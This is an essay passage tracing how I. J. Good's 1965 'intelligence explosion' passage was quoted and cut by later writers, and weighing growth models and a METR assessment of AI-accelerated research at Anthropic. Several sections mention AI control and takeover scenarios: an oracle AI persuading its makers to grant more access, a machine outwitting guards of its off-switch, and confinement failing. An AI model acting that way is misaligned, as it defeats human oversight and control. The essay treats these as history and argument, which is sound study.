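The paraphrases moved back and forth between machines that design better machines and a machine that improves itself. Chalmers, who worked directly from Good's text, returned to the first description, with each generation of machines designing the next. After him, the two descriptions appear together. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* gives the shortened passage, in which a machine designs better machines, and then explains that the machine "could improve its own intelligence faster and better than humans can". In the abstract of his 2013 report, Yudkowsky attributed to Good the thesis that a machine could "build a smarter version of itself", which combines Good's machine-building with Yudkowsky's self-improvement. Barrat described a machine that "repeatedly self-improved, or simply made smarter machines".

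None of this would have shocked Good, who had acknowledged in 1962 that a machine might improve itself, though he did not include that idea in the 1965 passage.

The change matters when people judge Good's argument by the paraphrase. Tyler thought that Good had defined his idea badly, and that an explosion needs only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm. Civilisation, including both people and machines, already does that. Nobody can design a modern processor without computers, and programs already find errors in other programs and rearrange their code. So he concluded that the explosion had been under way since the first brains evolved. He expected people to leave the process gradually, by checking the machines' code less and less often. This is a reasonable account of technological progress, but it leaves out Good's starting point, a machine far more intelligent than any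 human, and most of what made his prediction alarming.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) starts from a similar paraphrase but reaches the opposite verdict. It attributes to Good a machine capable of "redesigning itself" and the phrase "far beyond the human level in all respects", which does not occur in his passage. It then objects that in sixty years no system has shown sustained self-improvement without human help. That objection applies to Yudkowsky's mechanism. The lack of an explosion would count against Good only if an ultraintelligent machine had existed during those sixty years.

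### From a conditional to a warning

Good's passage is conditional, and his forecast that someone would build the machine comes elsewhere in the paper. Vinge joined the two with an ellipsis, so his readers read the argument and the forecast as one statement. The ellipsis showed that he had left text out, but the joined quotation probably helps explain why people came to think of the passage as a prediction.

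In 2012 Awret wrote that Good had "predicted the coming of a technological singularity", although Good didn't use that term. In his draft, Muehlhauser calls the passage one of the first serious arguments that all-powerful machines are "likely", and refers to "Good's predicted intelligence explosion". Nothing in the passage supports "likely". In the 2010 briefing that MIRI reissued, the Institute dropped the conditional altogether. It wrote that it did not know "exactly when the intelligence explosion will occur", as if only the date were in doubt.

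Yudkowsky's 2007 essay presented the intelligence explosion as a school of thought and counted Good among its advocates. The label suggested that Good was defending a position against other schools, when he had written a paragraph in a paper mostly about neural networks. In 2013 Yudkowsky called the idea a thesis, which was a better label. In his abstract, he claims only that the process "could" continue until machines vastly exceed human intelligence, which fits the evidence better than Good's "unquestionably." He spends the rest of the report considering how strongly to believe the thesis.

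Some retellings also stopped presenting the argument as a deduction from a definition. The FAQ follows Good's words with "The argument is this" and then a list of things computers had learned to do. A program proved theorems in 1956, Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and a robot called Adam formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast. MIRI then suggests that people may one day build a machine that designs AI better than they do. This gives a reason to expect the kind of machine that Good's passage begins by defining, but it is an extrapolation from a trend, and anyone who doubts the trend could still accept Good's deduction.

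Finally, the passage came to be treated as a warning. In his online book, Muehlhauser counted Good among those who "warned us" about machines surpassing people. But these writers left out Good's final condition, and nothing in the three sentences they quoted supports that reading. Without the condition, the sentences could be used to promote such machines.

### Whether the cut was fair

The cut is defensible because Chalmers and Yudkowsky were writing about whether machines would keep getting more intelligent, and the final condition has no bearing on that. Good himself dropped the condition when he repeated the "last invention" claim in his conclusions, as the sentence that Vinge added shows.

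These writers did discuss the danger. Three pages after the quotation, Chalmers lists "an end to the human race" among the possible results of an intelligence explosion, and a large part of his paper concerns how to get a good outcome. In a footnote, Yudkowsky says that whether it is good or bad for an AI to gain great power depends strictly on the AI's goals. He summarises this discussion briefly but calls it large and far beyond the scope of his paper. The clearest case is Muehlhauser's March 2012 history, which quotes the 1959 report, including Good's warning of extermination, immediately before the shortened passage. Its readers therefore saw a fuller statement of the control problem than the one Muehlhauser left out.

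The Institute also had a reason to disagree with the condition. A docile machine that tells people how to control it is close to what the FAQ calls a question-answering oracle, a superintelligent machine kept off the internet and used only for advice. MIRI argues there that this would not work for long. The machine's makers would be tempted to give it more access because it could then achieve more of their goals, and it might persuade them to do so. Other laboratories would also build machines of their own. The Institute could not have quoted Good's condition with approval, and explaining its objection would have taken up room in an introduction.

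But this defence doesn't explain why these authors also quoted the next sentence. The argument for growth is complete at "left far behind", and they could have stopped there. The claim about the last invention concerns what people will need to do afterwards, and they removed the one clause that limited it. The most likely reason is that the shortened claim makes a better ending. They could easily have marked the omission with an ellipsis.

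Omitting the clause can also mislead readers about Good. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020), a paper on AI and legal reasoning, quotes the shortened passage. It says that Good, "rather than emphasizing the dangers", urged people to build the machine as soon as possible, and it quotes the opening sentence of his paper as proof. This fairly describes his emphasis in 1965, but readers couldn't tell from the two quotations that Good had seen any danger.

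Barrat objected to this kind of selection. He thought the passage deserved its place in books and papers about AI, but that people almost always left out two important ideas. These were the opening sentence, which makes human survival depend on building the machine soon, and the final condition. He inferred from the opening sentence that Good thought humanity faced problems, such as the nuclear arms race, that only better thinking could solve. He inferred from the condition that Good was "acutely aware" that the machines might turn out disastrously and did not expect people to know how to control them unless a machine told them.

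The table supports his complaint about the condition. Of the seven texts there that quote the passage, five leave the condition out without marking the cut. *The last invention*, a blog post written when Cambridge University was setting up a centre to study existential risk, probably put both omissions together before he did. It quotes the opening sentence and the condition but interprets them very differently, calling the condition "a quick aside" and saying that Good did not think the dark scenario likely.

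On the 1965 paper alone, the blog post is closer to the truth. Sixteen words in a paper of nearly sixty pages are weak evidence of acute awareness, and Good did not explain how anyone would make the machine docile. Vinge had read the condition and still complained that Good failed to pursue the "most disturbing consequences". He thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Unlike Good, he considered how people might control it. He doubted that they could confine a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers. He also expected that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

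Barrat's case would have been stronger if he had used the 1959 report, where Good explicitly linked the explosion to the problem of control. Barrat dated the idea of an explosion to the talks of 1962, after Good had studied the perceptron for IBM. He also called the sentence with the condition the last in its paragraph, but in the transcription the two sentences about science fiction follow it. These matter to Barrat's argument because, if the neglected "point" was the whole preceding sentence, Good was complaining in 1965 that serious people ignored the question of control. Good may have meant only the claim about the last invention, and the wording is ambiguous.

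Of the two omissions that Barrat identified, the opening sentence makes Good look like an enthusiast and the condition makes him look cautious. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* restores only the opening sentence, which makes him look more one-sided than the three sentences do by themselves.

I think the cut did little harm to the argument, but it obscured part of the history. Anyone who first encountered Good through Chalmers's or Yudkowsky's quotation would have credited him with the idea of an intelligence explosion and assumed that someone else had first asked how to control it.

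### "Survival" and "extinction"

Barrat had always thought of Good as an optimist. He went to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had taught from 1967, to ask people who had known him how he came to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about it. At first she could not remember the occasion. On Barrat's last day there, she gave him some papers, which he read in his car.

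One of them was a short biography that Good had written in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. The organisers had asked for it, but nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat thought that probably only Pendleton knew it existed. Good wrote it playfully, in the third person. He recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper as his words during the Cold War, and said he now suspected "that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings".

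Taken literally, the new sentence means that the extinction of man *depends* on building the machine early, which is odd. Good was making a grim joke out of his own best line, and he said only that he suspected it. But his reason was serious. By 1998 he expected rivalry between countries to make the outcome uncontrollable, whereas in 1962 he had expected an American and a Russian machine to join together. Vinge had made a similar argument in 1993, writing that a government which banned such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

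Good still believed in the explosion when he wrote the note, since he could hardly have expected machines to take over without believing that they would surpass people. Pendleton had spoken of a change of mind about the explosion itself, but Good gave up only the hope that the machine would be docile, which was the passage's final condition. The change was also smaller than Barrat supposed when he called the note a U-turn. The confident opening of the 1965 paper was never Good's whole view, since he had written about extermination in 1959 and described in 1970 how a machine might outwit the people guarding its switch.

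In the 1998 note Good also repeated his 1965 line that man will probably "construct the deus ex machina in his own image". The line comes from the end of the 1965 paper's introduction, where he guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would resemble a brain. Next to the mention of lemmings in the 1998 note, the same words suggest a machine that has inherited its makers' faults.

The correction was never made in the paper. Virginia Tech's statistics department issued a reprint in March 2005, seven years after the note, and in the university's record of it, Good's text still begins with "The survival of man".

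## Whether the passage became the standard opening, 2014 to 2026

In August 2026 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical paper on AI systems that help to build their successors. Ord credits Good with introducing the idea and quotes the 1965 passage near the start to say what an intelligence explosion is. Thorstad quotes it for the same purpose in a 2024 paper against the singularity hypothesis, published in *Philosophical Studies*, though he argues that nobody has good reason to expect an intelligence explosion.

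Ord and Thorstad also both end the quotation at "left far behind". Chalmers and Yudkowsky had quoted the next sentence, about the last invention, but cut the final condition that limited its claim. Leaving out the whole sentence is fairer to Good, because what remains is a complete argument about growth.

Other authors do not open with Good's passage, and some cite Chalmers's paper instead of Good's. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites Chalmers for the idea that human-level systems would develop superintelligent ones, and Kurzweil for the loss of control that follows. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) calls Chalmers's argument influential and names Thorstad among the sceptics. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Good in a list with Bostrom, Hutter, Kurzweil, Vinge and Yudkowsky.

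Good also gets credit for ideas he didn't write. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a "strong" singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time and says Good anticipated it, though his words mention neither infinity nor a date. *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical post in the Interconnects newsletter, opens with Wikipedia's account of "I. J. Good's intelligence explosion model", which attributes to Good Yudkowsky's mechanism of an upgradable agent going through successive cycles of self-improvement.

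So the passage is a common opening, though hardly a compulsory one.

### Who made it common

Thorstad writes that Good introduced the hypothesis to philosophers. This is generous, since Good published in a computing annual that few philosophers can have read. Thorstad's own references suggest that Chalmers had a larger role. Thorstad treats Chalmers and Bostrom as the leading philosophical defenders of the hypothesis and gives each of them a section. He also cites Dennett, Heylighen, Nunn and Plotnitsky, who all wrote commentaries for the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper. Without that paper, Thorstad would have had far fewer philosophers to argue with. This is the best evidence of Chalmers's influence, but it shows that he created a debate, not that he made people quote Good.

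Small differences in punctuation and citation suggest that neither Ord nor Thorstad copied the passage from Chalmers. Both put the comma after "intelligence explosion" inside the quotation marks, whereas Chalmers's journal put it outside. Thorstad also gives a page number and dates Good's paper to 1966, where Chalmers has 1965. They may have used Good's paper or some other copy, though Chalmers could still have prompted them to look for the passage.

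The Singularity Institute's clearest influence was on vocabulary. Ord and Thorstad both quote Good's description of machines designing machines, but they call the process "recursive self-improvement", which is Yudkowsky's term. Ord says that he is following the recent literature and cites a document that Yudkowsky wrote for the Institute in 2001. Thorstad uses the term to define the hypothesis and then attributes the hypothesis to Good.

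The idea also spread by many other routes. Thorstad credits Vinge and Kurzweil with bringing the hypothesis to the public. Bostrom's bestselling *Superintelligence* (2014) quotes Good in its first chapter, and so does the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in its discussion of ultraintelligent machines. Not all academic interest came through Chalmers. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes a track on the singularity at a European computing and philosophy conference in 2009, the year before his paper appeared, and traces the term "singularity" to von Neumann.

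Citation counts could not separate these routes, because AI improved so much after 2012 that citations of almost anything about superintelligence would have risen, whoever had quoted it. A better test is to imagine the history without Chalmers and the Institute. Vinge had already quoted the passage in a widely read 1993 essay, and Russell and Norvig would still have taught it to students. People who think about AI would probably have known it well. It is much less likely that philosophers would have spent the 2010s arguing about its logic.

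### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers had hoped that someone would attack the proportionality thesis, his assumption that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad attacked it while accepting, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude.

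Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in about 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Thorstad uses world population as a cautionary example. It grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model fitted a hyperbola to population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad cites a projection of about 11 billion for 2100.

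Thorstad thinks that such a strong claim starts with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He doubts that the evidence exists, mainly because good ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry used more people and money to make up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines won't fix this, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

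Muehlhauser and Salamon had argued for a sudden jump once machines could do all the design work, whereas Thorstad expects bottlenecks to slow progress. New chip factories take time to build, for example, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponentially more computing has brought roughly linear gains. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks anyone who believes this to explain what they mean by "intelligence". That is a reasonable request, but the gains look linear partly because of the units used to measure them,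 as Ord notes about chess ratings.

Thorstad then argues that the evidence for the proportionality thesis is mostly Chalmers's example of Turing and the computer. He replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. The example also substitutes skill at design for intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

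Thorstad makes a similar objection to Bostrom. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom needs recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. He supported this by imagining that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort behind hardware improvements had grown enormously, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

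These are good objections to Chalmers and Bostrom. They apply less directly to Good, who stated no rate of growth and whose first machine is already far ahead of everyone. If each gain were smaller than the last, only his claim about an explosion would fail, but that is the claim people quote him for.

Thorstad's verdict softened slightly between versions. The abstract of his 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the abstract of the published article calls them "undersupported". The second word suits his argument better, since he mostly shows that advocates have not made their case.

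### Growth when ideas get harder to find

The obvious reply is that growth depends on two things, how fast the problem gets harder and how fast the research effort increases. If AI systems do the research, each discovery can also increase the effort. Ord sets out a simple version of the model that economists now use for this. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do. Then *A* grows at a rate proportional to

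*L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β),

where *L* is the amount of research labour, λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero means that each doubling of *A* takes longer than the last. But if the researchers are AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips, *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the rate becomes proportional to *A*^(1 + λ − β). Growth then accelerates whenever λ is greater than β.

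Suppose λ is 0.75, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year. With human researchers, the fifth doubling takes four years and the ninth takes sixteen. With AI researchers, the fifth takes six months and the ninth takes three months. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases. If β were 1 instead, the AI researchers would slow down too, and their fifth doubling would take two years.

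Thorstad knew that many advocates build diminishing returns into their models, and he never claimed that these returns alone rule out an explosion. The dispute is therefore about the size of two numbers, and the estimates are imprecise. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, answered recent sceptics in *rebooting the singularity*. Part of their case rests on measured returns to research in computing. A reader found a misplaced decimal point in one of the figures, for a method called linear programming. The corrected 90 per cent interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42, which allows either a slowdown (below 1) or acceleration (above 1).

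Readers also disputed whether twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research. Kirk-Giannini imagined copying Ava, a talented engineer, instead of hiring more people. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain, while a company that keeps hiring must accept weaker and weaker candidates. His critic thought a few Avas would be useful but a company staffed entirely by them would be a "groupthink factory". Both seem right about their own cases, but an explosion would require a great many copies.

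Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the hypothesis by retreating to a weaker version, which they think is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. Ord gives a reason to agree. Even if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, people would face a decade's worth of progress every year.

### Good's phrase with other mechanisms

Much recent work keeps the phrase "intelligence explosion" but applies it to rapid growth in something other than intelligence. Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, bases its core argument on the growth rates of human and AI research effort. The argument doesn't use Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine or his inference that such a machine could design better ones. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort could grow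 about 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year and the stock of chips for running models grows about two and a half times. In the year after the two efforts become equal, total effort would rise thirteenfold, from 2 units to about 26.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. To convey what that would be like, they imagine the years since 1925 happening ten times faster. The first atomic test then comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

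Thorstad's objections apply less to this argument than to Good's because it doesn't require any machine to design a better one. The trends in cost and chips come largely from human work, and they need only continue until AI matches human researchers and for a while afterwards. But the argument predicts an explosion of research, and the machines doing that research could all be about as clever as a good scientist. It relies mainly on large numbers of fast AI systems, which Chalmers had kept as a fallback in case his main argument failed.

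Economic models have the same emphasis. Ord remarks that a model of rising efficiency describes a "labour explosion", and that a real *intelligence* explosion has still to be modelled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats both kinds of return and combines them into one number. Each further 1 per cent of accumulated research raises the growth rate if this number is above 1 and lowers it if the number is below 1. At 1.2, the growth rate rises by 0.2 per cent. The number resembles Yudkowsky's *k*, but it is calculated from quantities that researchers can try to measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats the question as one about returns to software research, and finds the evidence mixed but compatible with very fast growth.

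A shortage of chips may still prevent an explosion, since researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running AI. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the answer depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If it can do so easily, software improvements alone can cause an explosion. Otherwise, adding more AI researchers eventually achieves nothing, and software alone could cause an explosion only if returns to research were so high that human researchers would have caused one without AI.

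Ord still starts from Good, but adds an analysis of generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. Better software for steering an existing model may take seconds to write, training a better model takes months, and a new method of making chips can take decades. Yudkowsky had made a related point with the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a given date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Chalmers's speed explosion, with its infinitely many doublings in four years, meets both conditions. If every generation takes at least a week, say, capability can't reach infinity by any date, however large the gains.

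Ord thinks there probably is such a minimum. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over from people, settle at a fast exponential rate, and level off as the systems approached some limit. That growth would be slower than hyperbolic but would still leave human intelligence far behind.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Good and Chalmers had no example of AI making AI research faster. The most direct evidence so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data.

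METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

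The finding supports Good's general idea that machines can help make better machines, but people still run the process. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic in 2026 therefore looks more like Muehlhauser and Salamon's half-automated team than Good's ultraintelligent machine.

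In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated how much help the researchers must be getting. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the output with the same experiments requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimated that roughly ten times the labour was needed. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

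If she is right, a tenfold increase in effective labour only doubled the pace of progress. That is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described, but it did not prevent progress from speeding up.

METR's comparison doesn't show that the proportionality thesis is true, because the thesis has to hold generation after generation and METR compared the pace of progress in only two periods. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, five years will bring ten years' worth of progress. If the pace doubles again every year, they will bring 62 years' worth. If the extra speed halves each year as ideas run out, they will bring about seven. The first year is the same in all three cases, so METR's measurement of that year doesn't show which one will happen.

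Cotra explains that even the middle path needs continual improvement, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI has to help more and more to hold the new pace. She also takes the steepest path seriously, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That counts against an early stall but doesn't settle whether later generations would stall.

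Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example applies here too, because METR's figure also covers only a single stretch of the curve. It is a much better example, since these systems do contribute to designing their successors, and it makes the hypothesis look less extraordinary than it did when Thorstad wrote. Ord's mathematics, however, generalizes the complaint. Returns over a finite period are some evidence about what comes next, but they can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

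The choice of measure adds to the difficulty, because nobody knows how many points on an index like METR's correspond to a 10 per cent gain in the ability to design AI. The index records scores on tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks.

Ord suggested that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. METR published no separate figures for those stages, and Anthropic redacted the details of bottlenecks, among other things.
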